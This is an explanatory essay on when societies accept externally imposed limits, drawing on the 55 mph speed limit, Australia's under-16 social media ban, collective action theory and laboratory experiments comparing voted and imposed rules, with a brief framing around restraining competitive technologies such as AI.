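# When Societies Accept Limits Imposed on Them, and What This Means for Restraining Competitive Technologies

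## What counts as accepting an imposed limit, and what counts as accepting it in time

People live under many limits they did not choose, such as wartime rations, fishing quotas, speed limits, bans on chemicals and treaty ceilings on weapons. Some last for decades and others end within a few years, and economists, psychologists, historians and political scientists have tried to explain why. The question also matters for technologies that firms and states compete to develop, including advanced AI, because a limit on such a technology may have to come before anyone has felt the harm it is meant to prevent.

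Two limits from the early 1970s had different outcomes. When biologists began to recombine DNA from different organisms, some experts warned that a modified organism might escape and spread catastrophically. The research paused under a moratorium while specialists assessed the danger. According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, it resumed under stricter laboratory rules once enough of them had gained confidence. In January 1974, during an oil embargo, the United States Congress set a speed limit of 55 miles per hour on every highway in the country. Large numbers of drivers broke it for years. Congress loosened the limit in 1987 and, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, ended it with an act of 28 November 1995. These cases show the range of outcomes that needs explaining, but they are too different to prove anything. The moratorium was a temporary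 pause in a small community of laboratories that relied on public money, while the speed limit was a standing rule for every driver in the nation.

### Where imposed limits come from

An externally imposed limit is a cap, ban or quota on a whole group that its members did not individually choose. It can come from nature, as when a reservoir runs low, or from an authority's law or command. It can also come from an agreement among others, as when governments sign a treaty that binds firms that took no part in the negotiations.

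Limits often come from both shortage and command, as British rationing did in the Second World War. *Speed Limits for Motor Vehicles* (Segal 1987), a Congressional Research Service briefing, describes how the oil embargo of October 1973 turned speed limits, which Americans had left to their states, into a national matter within three months. When the oil came back, shortage no longer justified the national limit. But road deaths had dropped from 54,052 in 1973 to 45,196 in 1974, safety experts credited most of the drop to lower speeds, and Congress made the limit permanent that December.

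The source of a limit affects what accepting it can mean. People cannot undo a drought, so they can only accept or reject the rule for sharing the remaining water. A law or a treaty can outlast the conditions that produced it, and people can vote to undo it.

### Approval, compliance and non-repeal

Acceptance can mean approving of a limit, complying with it, or leaving it in place when repeal is possible. These can differ widely, as they did with the 55 mph speed limit in the United States. In a Gallup poll released in 1986, 66% of Americans favoured the limit and 32% opposed it, while 17% said they obeyed it all the time and 54% most of the time. Some surveys found as many as 75% of motorists exceeding it. States stood to lose federal money unless at least half their drivers obeyed, and Segal reports allegations that some states placed their speed-measuring devices on steep upgrades or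 stationed troopers in plain view beside the devices. One leading maker of radar detectors sold 400,000 in 1985, 46% more than the year before. *Deep-Six 55* (1985), a polemic for repeal in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, conceded that 70% of the public supported the law and compared the disobedience to Prohibition.

Repeal did not follow majority opinion either. In a 1985 survey by the American Automobile Association, 72% wanted to keep the limit, and 55% opposed raising it even on rural stretches of interstate highway. Two years later, after a House vote of 217 to 206, Congress let the states raise it there. In a press release, *Fourteen-Year Battle Ends National Speed Limit*, the president of the National Motorists Association credited the group with the final repeal and recalled that nobody took the group seriously in 1982, when polls put support for the limit at 80%. Lobbies naturally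 overstate their part, but a majority that approves of a rule and regularly breaks it probably gives legislators little reason to defend it against people who strongly oppose it.

Australia's age limit for social media shows a similar gap between approval and compliance, but the political result so far has been the opposite. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Pew Research Center's *What Do Australians Think About Social Media Restrictions for Kids?* (2026) reports that 82% of adults support the restriction. Yet *Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports that the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on a restricted platform fell only from 52.4% to 42.1% after three months. The share using social media at all, with or without an account,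 fell from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to the regulator's summary, eSafety (2026). The government responded by strengthening the law and doubling the maximum fine.

One likely reason for the difference is who was disobeying. The Australian law binds platforms and does not penalize children or parents. Children most often said they still had an account because the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Governments tend to respond to weak compliance with enforcement when a handful of companies are responsible, but with repeal when millions of voters are. The Australian rule is also newer than the speed limit was when Congress loosened it after thirteen years.

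Measured approval depends on the question and on who answers it. eSafety found that 68.6% of parents were at least somewhat supportive before the law took effect and 68.1% were three months after, while Pew Research Center found 82% support among parents of under-16s. The children's ages may explain part of the gap, since eSafety surveyed parents of 10- to 15-year-olds and Pew found that parents of younger children were more supportive. eSafety has not yet asked the children whether they approve.

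Living under a limit can also change people's view of it and their willingness to do what it requires. Reactance is the urge to resist a rule because it threatens a freedom. Rationalisation has the opposite effect, as people come to see a rule more favourably because they cannot escape it. Control aversion is being less willing to do something when an authority enforces it than when it is voluntary. Crowding out is the weakening of people's own motive to cooperate once a rule or payment is introduced.

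No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Theoretical models show what follows from given incentives, but not whether people have those incentives. Experiments can isolate a cause, though usually with small stakes and for a short time. Surveys measure approval but predict behavior poorly, and when opinion shifts after a rule takes effect, something other than the rule may have caused the shift. Histories of scarcity, disasters and legal controls document actual compliance and repeal, but the cases are few and their many causes are hard to separate.

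### Who is bound, who benefits and who pays

Many limits address a collective action problem, in which all gain if all hold back, but each gains by not holding back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains the reasoning behind one common form of it. For example, if the other factories in a smoky town cut their smoke, a factory owner breathes cleaner air without paying for it. If they don't, cutting one factory's smoke will hardly improve the air. Either way, the owner does better by continuing to pollute, and when every owner reasons like this, all of them breathe worse air than they would under a common limit.

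Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured such a trap in dollars. They asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their TikTok accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. Active users wanted $55 on average. The researchers then offered a deactivation covering all participating students at the university, which would go ahead if two-thirds of the student body signed up. Under that offer, users would pay $24 on average to have everyone leave, themselves included, and 60% were willing to pay something. For Instagram, users wanted an average of $47 to deactivate alone and would pay an average of $6 to have everyone leave.

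When the researchers repeated the exercise with navigation apps, students on average still wanted those to exist, so a general dislike of technology does not explain the result. The sample is a weakness, because only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people willing to consider quitting may differ from the rest. Even so, the experiment shows that refusing to give something up while others keep it is poor evidence of opposition to a limit on everybody. Many of these students lacked assurance, meaning good reason to believe that others are bound by the limit and will keep to it. A related idea is contingent consent, a willingness to comply if one trusts the authority and others comply too.

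Assurance does less for people who would lose even if everyone complied. A National Academy of Sciences panel, whose 1984 findings Segal summarises, estimated that the 55 mph limit was saving 2,000 to 4,000 lives a year and a little under 2% of highway fuel, but adding a billion hours of travel. Those hours fell unevenly. Each life saved on rural interstates took about four times as much extra travel time as on the rest of the highway system. Truckers, whose income depended on time, demanded repeal when they struck in January 1983, and members from western states sponsored nearly all the bills to change the limit in the 1985–86 Congress. A driver crossing an empty western state also had no substitute, meaning an alternative that supplies most of the benefit the limit takes away.

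The hardest case is one in which the people who would have to hold back never live at the same time as the people who would benefit. If today's rich and old burn fuel and the poor of a later generation bear the damage, the lack of a limit does not make the people burning it worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore says that climate change, as a matter between individuals, is not a collective action problem but "worse than that". It is still a collective action problem between nations, which persist across generations.

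### The timing condition

A limit can fail because it came too late, even if people approve of it, comply with it and keep it permanently in law. A society adopts an anticipatory limit before the harm it addresses becomes severe, and a reactive limit afterward. The point of no return is the moment after which no limit can prevent the harm. It often lies at a threshold, a level of use or damage beyond which losses become sudden and large.

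Let A be the date of acceptance, D the delay before the limit works, and N the point of no return. The limit comes in time only if

A + D ≤ N.

Suppose that a harm becomes visible in year 12 and irreversible in year 15, and that a limit takes five years to work. A society must then accept the limit by year 10, two years before anyone sees the harm. If it accepts the limit in year 12, the limit starts working in year 17, two years too late.

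A reactive limit can succeed only if the time between visible and irreversible harm is at least as long as the delay. In the example, that time is three years and the delay is five. Detecting the harm earlier would help, and so would shortening the delay. If the society drafted the law and trained inspectors beforehand, the delay might fall to two years, which would leave one year to argue after the harm appeared.

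The delay runs from the adoption of a limit until enough people or firms comply with it. Approval in a poll does not count as adoption. The speed limit took effect sixty days after it became law. In Australia, the regulator began writing to technology companies in August 2025 and the duty took effect in December, but in the following March and April most children who had held accounts before the law still had one.

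In *Climate tipping points*, Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019) apply the same comparison to the climate. They define urgency as reaction time divided by the intervention time left, and write that "we have lost control" once that ratio exceeds one. They argue that the time left to prevent tipping may already have shrunk towards zero, while reaching net zero emissions would take at least thirty years.

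One complication in their paper is that people may not know where the point of no return lies. Estimates for the Amazon rainforest ranged from 20% to 40% of forest cover lost, when about 17% was already gone. Another complication is that a limit imposed too late to prevent a harm may still slow it. Ice sheets past their tipping point could take ten thousand years to melt at 1.5°C of warming but less than a thousand above 2°C, so limiting warming could give people much more time to move coastal cities.

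### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the classic account of why societies act too late in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Collingridge called the main cause entrenchment, meaning that other technologies and whole ways of working come to depend on the new one. Competition between firms or states makes this worse, because rivals racing to improve the same technology stop looking for alternatives.

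Entrenchment makes the delay in the timing condition grow the longer a society waits. Suppose that each year of waiting adds half a year, so that the five years needed in year 10 have become six by year 12. The society that waits for visible harm now gets its limit in year 18, three years late instead of two. Politics also adds to the delay. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread over everyone. The people who would lose from a limit can therefore organise before those who would gain from it know that it matters to them.

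The dilemma is too strong if taken as a law. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, trace it to assumptions about time, knowledge and power that they think no longer hold, and object that Collingridge never clearly defines "early" and "late". The timing condition gives one way to define "late", as when the delay exceeds the time left. Regulation has also often succeeded. New machines often do harm in familiar ways, such as through smoke from combustion, and regulators can foresee this harm without understanding the machine. They usually still act late, after millions of dirty cars are on the road, and then catch up. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this as success only where nature can withstand the damage in the meantime without collapsing.

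The DNA moratorium is a different kind of exception. Knowledge was very poor, but control was strong because funders and a close-knit profession could stop the work. No catastrophe followed when the work resumed, which could reflect either sound judgement or a lucky gamble. The same doubt applies to anticipatory limits generally, since a limit that prevents a harm also removes the best evidence that it was needed.

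Collingridge's remedy was to favour technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct, with many small units instead of a few huge ones and little money sunk in advance. This keeps the delay short, so a society can learn from harm before it acts and still meet the timing condition. Liebert and Schmidt object that applying his criteria strictly might mean developing no new technologies at all.

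## What theories of collective action predict

People have to accept an anticipatory limit before anyone can point to serious harm, so its supporters need to offer some other reason to hold back. Economists and political scientists have proposed several such reasons since the late 1960s. They disagree about whether people need an enforcer or only confidence in one another, and about who is fit to enforce a limit.

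### Coercion or assurance

The biologist Garrett Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, imagined a pasture open to every herder. Whoever adds an animal keeps the gain from it but shares the damage from overgrazing with the others, so herders go on adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin thought appeals to conscience were worse than useless, because conscientious people would hold back and the rest would profit. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". He gave the example of compulsory taxes, which people grumble about but accept because voluntary taxes would favour those without a conscience.

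Hardin's argument predicts that when a majority agrees to a rule and somebody enforces it on everyone, people will comply with it and won't repeal it, though they will approve of it grudgingly at best. Groups that restrain themselves for generations with nobody to compel them would count against the argument, as would a rule that failed despite majority support and real enforcement. The 55 mph speed limit had majority support, but it is a weak counterexample because some states reportedly enforced it half-heartedly.

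The economist Thomas Schelling opened *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) with the case of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, who had been struck in the head by a hockey stick. *Newsweek* asked why players still went without helmets. One player admitted that going without one was foolish, but said that if the league required helmets "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". Another, Don Awrey, said that seeing Green's condition had persuaded him to start wearing one, but Schelling noted that Boston's television viewers knew he didn't.

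Schelling sorted such situations by what happens once everyone has switched. Sometimes the new arrangement is self-enforcing. When all drivers keep to the right, nobody gains by keeping to the left, so a rule only has to get people to switch together. In other cases each person still gains by switching back, and the rule needs coercion or an enforceable contract for as long as it lasts. Whaling can work like this, since a ship outside an agreement to limit catches can take more whales the more the other ships restrict theirs. If enough outsiders hunt without restraint, the ships that limit their catch gain nothing by it, however many they are.

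Helmets could belong in either group. A player who feared ridicule would be happy to keep his helmet on once everyone wore one, but a player who thought it slowed him down would still want to take it off. Compulsion can also change how other people see a choice. Schelling pointed out that a player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, while nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires.

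This account predicts that people who refuse to hold back alone will often approve of a rule for everyone and comply with it without much resentment. Widespread reactance or control aversion would be evidence against it, since people would then resist even a rule that bound everyone.

Amartya Sen (1967) had already drawn a similar distinction in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, while working on how much a society should save for the future. Peter Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, restates the two games Sen compared. The first, which Sen called the isolation paradox, is a prisoner's dilemma extended to many people. The factory owners in the smoky town face this game, since each does better by polluting, whatever the others do. In the second, the assurance problem, cooperating is each person's best choice if everyone else cooperates, but not otherwise.

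In Sen's assurance problem, people will therefore accept a limit if they believe that others will comply, and penalties matter mainly because they make this believable. In the prisoner's dilemma the same belief doesn't help, because a person who is certain that everyone else will comply still gains by cheating. One way to tell the games apart in practice is to stop enforcing a rule that everybody keeps. If compliance continues, people probably needed only assurance. If they start cheating while still confident that others will comply, they aren't in an assurance problem.

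Assurance can be fragile. In Hammond's version for large populations, people benefit from cooperating only if practically everyone else cooperates, so even a small minority of cheats would undo cooperation. That assumption is extreme. In Schelling's diagrams, the number of cooperators needed before the rest want to join can be well short of everyone.

### Rules made by insiders and outsiders

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom criticized Hardin's reliance on an outside enforcer in *Governing the Commons* (1990). One of her arguments uses a game between two herders. If both hold back, each earns 10. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. If both overgraze, neither earns anything. An inspector who never makes mistakes and fines every overgrazer 2 solves the problem, because a herder whose neighbour holds back now earns 9 by overgrazing and 10 by holding back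 too.

But suppose the inspector judges correctly only 70% of the time. An overgrazer then pays an average fine of 1.4 and keeps 9.6. A herder who holds back pays an average of 0.6 in mistaken fines and keeps 9.4, so overgrazing is again the better choice. To deter it, the inspector has to be right more than 75% of the time. Herders who see each other's animals every day may be accurate enough, even if an official from the capital is not.

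Ostrom compared lasting and failed arrangements for sharing pastures, forests, irrigation water and fisheries, and drew eight design principles from those that lasted. In these, the boundaries of the resource are clear, and so is who may use it. The rules suit local conditions, and most of the people they bind can take part in changing them. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. Penalties start small and rise for repeated or serious offences. Users have inexpensive ways to settle disputes, and outside governments respect their right to make rules. Where the resource is part of a larger system, small groups of users organise within larger ones.

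According to Ostrom, people comply when they helped make the rule and can see others keeping it. Outsiders' rules tend to fail because outsiders know less and may remove working local rules without putting anything effective in their place. The theory would be weakened if users kept complying with a distant authority's quota on which they had no say, or if a system that met all eight principles collapsed. Its range is also limited, because Ostrom studied only resources within a single country on which between 50 and 15,000 people depended heavily.

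In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), the political scientist Margaret Levi studied military service, one of the heaviest demands that governments make on millions of strangers, over two hundred years in six democracies. Levi's theory of contingent consent is that citizens are more likely to comply when they think the government makes and carries out its policies fairly, and when they believe that other citizens are doing their share. A chapter of the book, *The Contingencies of Consent*, adds that willing citizens become less willing when they discover that others are shirking. According to another chapter, *The Institution of Conscription*, citizens expect a draft, at a minimum, to follow a formula that is written into law and treats people relatively equally.

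The record of military service supports this only in part. French Canadians opposed conscription in the First World War, and after the government imposed it in 1917, some evaded the draft or deserted. *Giving and Refusing Consent*, Levi's chapter on Canada, contrasts them with Black Americans, who volunteered for Vietnam in disproportionate numbers, and the Irish, who did the same for the British military in the nineteenth century, although both groups faced discrimination. The popular explanation is that poor and unemployed young men are more likely to enlist. If so, people may comply because they need what a government offers, even when they have good reason to distrust it.

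When refusal is punished, it is hard to tell whether people who comply also consent. In *A Weapon Against War*, Levi and DeTray (1992) report that about 64,700 of 24 million American registrants claimed to be conscientious objectors in the First World War. The army inducted 20,873 of them and sent them to camps, where other soldiers verbally abused many of them and physically abused some. About 80% soon gave up their objection, though probably not because the government had won their trust. Levi and DeTray expect that if people already doubt the justice of a war, more of them will object when objecting brings less hardship.

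They also observe that a general interest in fighting is clearest when a country is under attack, and more doubtful when the threat is far away. Limits adopted before any harm occurs have the same problem. Fair administration may not solve it. Levi (2019) argues in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* that a government can keep its promises and treat people fairly and still lack legitimacy, because people must also accept the reasons it gives for its policies.

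### Approaching catastrophes

No government has the authority to punish states that free-ride, so treaties between states have to hold without an enforcer. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Scott Barrett (2013) asked whether the fear of crossing a dangerous threshold could deter free-riding instead. He concluded that it could if countries knew where the threshold was.

Ten countries in a prisoner's dilemma each decide whether to cut their emissions. A cut takes 3 from the country that makes it and gives 1 to every country, including that one. If all ten cut, each ends up with 10 − 3 = 7. But whatever the others do, a country that cuts loses 3 and gets only 1 back, so none cuts.

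Now suppose that a catastrophe will occur unless at least eight countries cut, and that every country would lose 15 in it. If exactly eight cut, each of them gets 8 − 3 = 5. A country that quits saves 3 but loses 16, which is 15 from the catastrophe plus the benefit of 1 from its own cut. All eight therefore continue, and the other two get a benefit of 8 without cutting. Economists call this an equilibrium, meaning that no country can do better by changing only its own choice.

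It is also an equilibrium for no country to cut. A country that cuts alone gives up 3, gets back 1 and still suffers the catastrophe. The countries' problem now resembles Sen's assurance problem, because each of the eight wants to cut if it can count on the other seven to do so. A treaty can provide that assurance by naming the eight and taking effect only when all of them have ratified it.

In Barrett's own model, every country joins. If one withdrew, the remaining members would reduce their cuts just enough that the country that left would find it worthwhile to make up the difference itself. It would then do more outside the treaty than inside it, so it has no reason to leave.

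Suppose next that nobody knows the threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere from one cut to ten. Each additional cut then lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, which is worth 1.5 to each country. With the ordinary benefit of 1, a country gains 2.5 by cutting but gives up 3, so none cuts. The catastrophe is then certain, and each country loses 15. If all ten had cut, they would certainly have avoided it, and each would have gained 7.

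Let p be the probability that one more cut makes the difference between catastrophe and safety. A country cuts only if

1 + 15p > 3,

which means that p must be above 2/15, or about 13%. When the threshold is known and seven others are cutting, p is 100%. With ten equally likely thresholds it is 10%. If scientists could narrow the range to seven equally likely values, from four to ten, p would rise to about 14% for a country that expected the other nine to cut, and a treaty among all ten could hold. With eight possible values it could not. Barrett and Dannenberg found a dividing line of this kind in laboratory games.

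In Barrett's model, uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be hinders cooperation much less than uncertainty about the threshold. If the loss is equally likely to be 5 or 25, its average is still 15, and countries that know the threshold make the same choices as before. Finding out where the danger begins therefore helps a treaty more than finding out how bad the catastrophe would be. That is discouraging for anticipatory limits, because people often learn where a threshold was only by crossing it.

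A catastrophe can also be worth preventing but too small to keep countries in a treaty. In Barrett's example, twenty countries must each make 30 units of cuts to prevent the catastrophe, and each additional unit costs more than the last. Prevention is worthwhile for the group if the catastrophe would cost each country at least 50. But a country that quits while the others carry on saves 420.5, after allowing for the ordinary benefits it gives up, so it will stay only if the catastrophe would cost it at least that much. If the loss is between 50 and 420.5, the countries are again in a prisoner's dilemma.

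Barrett assumes that countries are identical, self-interested and not averse to risk, and that they decide only once. Real governments may be more cautious or more public-spirited. There would be good reason to doubt the theory if governments made deep cuts together without enforcement despite great uncertainty about the threshold, or if they kept failing to agree when they knew the threshold and the loss was enormous.

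### Changing the payoffs

Monitoring alone does not help countries in a prisoner's dilemma, because each prefers not to cut even when it is sure the others will. Monitoring helps when a country wants to cut provided that seven others do, because it needs to know whether they are cutting. Schelling applied this to weapons that a person may want to carry only if others do. Reliable checks on who is armed could then help even where nobody can ban the weapons.

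A penalty reduces the gain from not cutting by the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. In the example without a threshold, not cutting saves a country 2, so a fine of 6 works only if inspectors catch more than a third of offenders. With the unknown threshold, not cutting saves only 0.5, so a one-in-ten chance of the same fine is enough. Fear of an uncertain catastrophe can't sustain cooperation by itself in this example, but it reduces the enforcement needed. Somebody still has to impose the fine, and Barrett considers states' credible means of punishing one another generally weak.

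Trade sanctions let the members of a treaty penalise outsiders. In the version without a threshold, suppose that each member's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.5. While there are no members there is no penalty, and everyone stays out. Once five countries have joined, a sixth would lose 2.5 in trade by staying out but save only 2, so it joins, and then the rest do. According to Barrett, trade restrictions turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game in this way under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The example ignores what members lose by giving up the trade. If they would lose too much, outsiders won't believe the threat.

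A substitute lowers the cost of holding back. If it reduced the cost of a cut from 3 to 2.4, every country would cut even with the unknown threshold, since a country gains 2.5 from each cut it makes. Without a threshold, the cost would have to fall below 1. The switch to a substitute may also become self-reinforcing. A commentary published by LSE describes the hope that ordinary economic forces will complete the switch once investment in low-carbon technology is large enough and businesses depend on the new markets. Barrett sees a similar opportunity in treaties that set technology standards, because each country gains more from adopting a standard as others adopt it.

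### Where the theories conflict

Hardin and Ostrom would give different advice to a government worried about overfishing. Hardin would have it obtain majority consent and then compel everyone to comply. Ostrom would first ask what rules the fishers already had, and would expect enforcement that ignored those rules to fail. They disagree partly because they had different situations in mind. Hardin's herders have no rules and no way of making any, while the users Ostrom studied often had rules and a way of making them. Ostrom also accepted penalties, which are part of her eight principles.

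Theorists still disagree about whether people need a state to restrain them. Michael Taylor, in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, questions the usual argument that they do. He asks whether the prisoner's dilemma describes people's preferences correctly and whether, even if it does, people who face it repeatedly might cooperate voluntarily. Levi's position is between Hardin's and Ostrom's. Levi (1996), in *A State of Trust*, accepts that governments have at times destroyed trust between people, but argues that they are sometimes crucial in creating it if they use coercion properly. Levi (2019) counts the will and ability to punish free riders among the marks of a trustworthy government. If Levi is right, the same penalty should produce more compliance under a government that people consider fair.

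Competing firms usually have a government above them that could act as Hardin's enforcer, although it may know less about their work than they do, which was Ostrom's objection. Competing states have no such government, so they have to watch one another, as Ostrom's herders do, or find sanctions and substitutes that make compliance in each state's interest.

Schelling and Ostrom also differ on how much it matters who makes the rule. Schelling's hockey player was content for the league to impose helmets and didn't ask to help write the rule. Ostrom would expect people to follow a rule more reliably if they had a say in it. Researchers can test this by giving several groups the same rule and letting only some of the groups choose it.

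## Experiments comparing imposed rules with chosen ones, and known dangers with uncertain ones

Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports Ostrom. Farmers are less likely to break irrigation rules that they crafted themselves, and tax evasion is lower in Swiss cantons where citizens take more part in politics. But Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) point out in *Institutions and Behavior* that people who make their own rules may differ from others in ways that also affect their behavior. The same problem arises when some laboratory groups are allowed to choose a rule, since a group that votes to fine cheats probably contains more people who dislike cheating. To solve it, they had everyone vote and then let a computer ignore some of the votes.

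### A vote that a computer could override

The researchers put 276 undergraduates at Brown University into groups of four. In each of ten rounds, each student played a prisoner's dilemma with another member of the group. Two players who cooperated earned 50 points each, and two who defected earned 40 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator earned 10. Cooperation fell from 32% in the first round to 7% in the tenth.

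The students then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. The fine would cut the defector's earnings from 60 points to 48 and turn the game into an assurance problem, in which cooperating would earn more on average than defecting only if the partner was more than 94% likely to cooperate.

Only 53% voted for the fine. The computer then decided at random, group by group, whether to count the votes. Where it counted them, the majority won. Where it didn't, it introduced the fine or left it out at random. Students learned whether their votes had counted and whether the fine applied, but not how many people had voted for it. The researchers could therefore compare students who had voted the same way and now faced the same payoffs, but whose groups had got those payoffs by different routes. These are the shares who cooperated in the first round after the vote:

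| | Fine, chosen by vote | Fine, imposed by computer | No fine, chosen by vote | No fine, imposed by computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for the fine | 82% | 58% | 24% | 24% |
| Voted against it | 41% | 42% | 15% | 4% |
| All students | 72% | 50% | 18% | 15% |

Supporters of the fine cooperated much more when their group had voted for it than when the computer imposed it, and the gap lasted through the remaining rounds. Opponents at first behaved the same in both cases. A few rounds later they cooperated more under a chosen fine, partly because they kept meeting cooperative supporters, but this increase faded.

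Groups that chose the fine cooperated about 55 percentage points more than groups that rejected it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to the fine itself, 14 to the group having chosen it, and 4 to differences between the people in the two sets of groups. Choosing the fine therefore increased cooperation, but an imposed fine still produced most of the improvement.

A chosen fine might work better simply because players learn that others voted for it, which gives them some assurance. To test this, the researchers ran new sessions in which the computer usually imposed the fine and told some groups that at least two of the four members had voted for it. Supporters who knew this cooperated 62.5% of the time, well below the 82% under a chosen fine. The researchers conclude that information explains only about a fifth of the effect. The test may understate the role of assurance,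 though, because hearing that two of four people want a fine gives much less assurance than being 94% sure of a partner.

The statistical support is also uneven. The cleanest comparison comes from groups that split two against two, because chance alone decided whether their fine came from the vote or the computer. These groups cooperated 52% of the time under a chosen fine and 44% under an imposed one, but there were too few of them to rule out luck. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, reanalysed the whole experiment with a different method and put the effect of choosing the fine at 13 percentage points, close to the original estimate.

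The same paper reports a new experiment in which choosing made no clear difference. Students at the University of York added up numbers for twenty minutes, either for a flat £8 or for 25 pence per correct answer. Some groups of three voted on how they would be paid, and the computer decided for the others. Output roughly doubled, from 21 correct sums to 41, when the computer imposed payment per answer. When groups chose it, output was 45 after adjusting for who had voted for it, but the difference between 41 and 45 could easily be chance. No student's pay in this task depended on what the others did. The researchers suggest that having a say may matter mainly when people's best choice depends on what they expect others to do, as in an assurance problem.

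It is also uncertain whose behavior a vote changes. In the Brown experiment, the people who responded to a democratic decision were those who supported the new payoffs. *The influence of indirect democracy and leadership choice on cooperation* describes a variant in which people who had not initially wanted the new payoffs responded strongly. A leader whom the experimenters appointed at random got no more cooperation than a change they imposed directly.

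### A weakly enforced rule in Colombian villages

An outside rule can also weaken the restraint that people already show. *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) tested this with 112 people in rural Colombia who relied on local forests. In groups of eight, each person decided how many months a year, from zero to eight, to spend collecting firewood. Collecting more caused more soil erosion, which dirtied the whole group's water. Many participants faced this problem in real life. In the village of Encino, for example, people took nearly untreated water from rivers below the forests where they cut wood.

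The group earned the most if everyone collected for one month. If they all considered only their own earnings, they would collect for six months and each earn about a quarter of what they could have earned. In the opening rounds, when they could not talk and had no rule, they averaged about 4.4 months, so they were already collecting less than self-interest alone would lead them to.

Nine of the 14 groups then got three minutes to talk between rounds. The other five could not talk, but faced a rule that nobody should collect for more than one month. After each round, a die and a draw from a hat decided whether a monitor would inspect someone. Each player had a one-in-sixteen chance of being inspected, and an inspected player paid 100 points for every month over the limit. The expected fine was therefore only 6.25 points per extra month, too little to make following the rule profitable, but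 enough that purely self-interested players should have collected for five months instead of six.

At first the rule worked well. Average collection fell below two months in the first round and was 2.6 months over the first three. By the last three rounds it was back to 4.1 months, not statistically different from its level just before the rule. Earnings rose from 403 pesos a round to 537, then fell to 366, less than the groups had earned without the rule. The groups that could talk made a smaller but lasting improvement. Their average collection fell from 4.4 months to 3.5 and stayed near that level, while their earnings rose from 370 pesos a round to 471.

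Cardenas and colleagues interpret this as crowding out, meaning that the fine weakened the restraint villagers already showed. For every decision, they calculated how many months of collecting would have earned that player the most, given what the others did and the expected fine. Villagers collected for 3.5 months less than that just before the rule, but only 1.7 months less by the end. If their earlier restraint had held, the fine should have kept collection below its old level, but collection returned to that level.

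It may have shrunk because villagers felt that the rule relieved them of responsibility, or because they saw others breaking the rule and rarely being penalized. If the second explanation is right, villagers lost assurance that others would comply, and stricter enforcement might restore it. Unlike the rest, one of the five groups became more restrained under the rule, and its members earned 641 pesos a round at the end, against 296 in the other four. The experiment shows that conversation can outperform a weak outside rule. But because no group voted on the limit, it can't show whether the same rule would have lasted longer if the villagers had chosen it.

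Payments can have a similar effect. Cardenas and colleagues cite research by Frey and Oberholzer-Gee in which Swiss residents were about twice as willing to accept a nuclear waste site in their community when nobody offered them compensation.

### When choosing a rule makes no difference

The experiments that followed show that the effect of letting people choose a rule depends heavily on the size of its penalty. *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* (Dannenberg and Gallier, 2020) reviews 39 studies in which participants could influence the rules of a game before playing it. When the penalty is large enough that people earn more by cooperating whatever others do, nearly everyone cooperates, and it hardly matters who chose the penalty. In one such study by Tyran and Feld, people contributed 96% of their money to the group under a rule they had chosen and 93% under an imposed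 one. When the penalty is too small to remove the gain from free-riding, the gap is often much wider. An earlier study by Feld and Tyran found contributions of 71% under a chosen rule of this kind and 38% under an imposed one.

Real rules are often weakly enforced, like the Colombian quota or the 55 mph speed limit, and voting on a rule beforehand doesn't reliably make up for a lack of inspectors. Kingsley and Brown (2016), in *Endogenous and costly institutional deterrence in a public good experiment*, had groups pay for a central authority whose cost rose with the number of members it was likely to monitor. They found no significant benefit from letting groups choose how much monitoring to have. When a group chose an authority too weak to deter free-riding, contributions tended to fall.

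*Is There a Dividend of Democracy* (Markussen and Tyran, 2023) reviews experiments in which people could still gain by free-riding after their group had adopted a rule. Many of the experiments found that people cooperated more under rules they had voted for, but enough did not that Markussen and Tyran do not treat the effect as an established pattern. They suspect that culture explains some of the difference in results, because a vote seems to give a rule more legitimacy in some places than in others.

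*Cooperation and Authoritarian Values* (Vollan, Landmann and colleagues, 2013) tested that idea in China with 150 students at a university in Beijing and 149 factory workers in Hubei province. Participants played in groups of three, each with ten tokens. Each token put into the common pot paid half a token to every member, including the giver. Under the rule, anyone who gave fewer than ten tokens lost two. The penalty was weak, because someone who kept everything still ended up three tokens better off than if they had given all ten.

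The participants contributed 47% of their tokens without the rule and 60% when the experimenters imposed it. When groups could vote on the rule, the average was only 50%, mainly because most groups rejected it. Groups that adopted it contributed 59%, almost the same as groups that had it imposed on them. In a very similar game, Tyran and Feld had found contributions of 64% under a chosen rule and 38% under an imposed one. The chosen rule did about as well in both studies, but the Chinese participants followed an imposed rule more readily.

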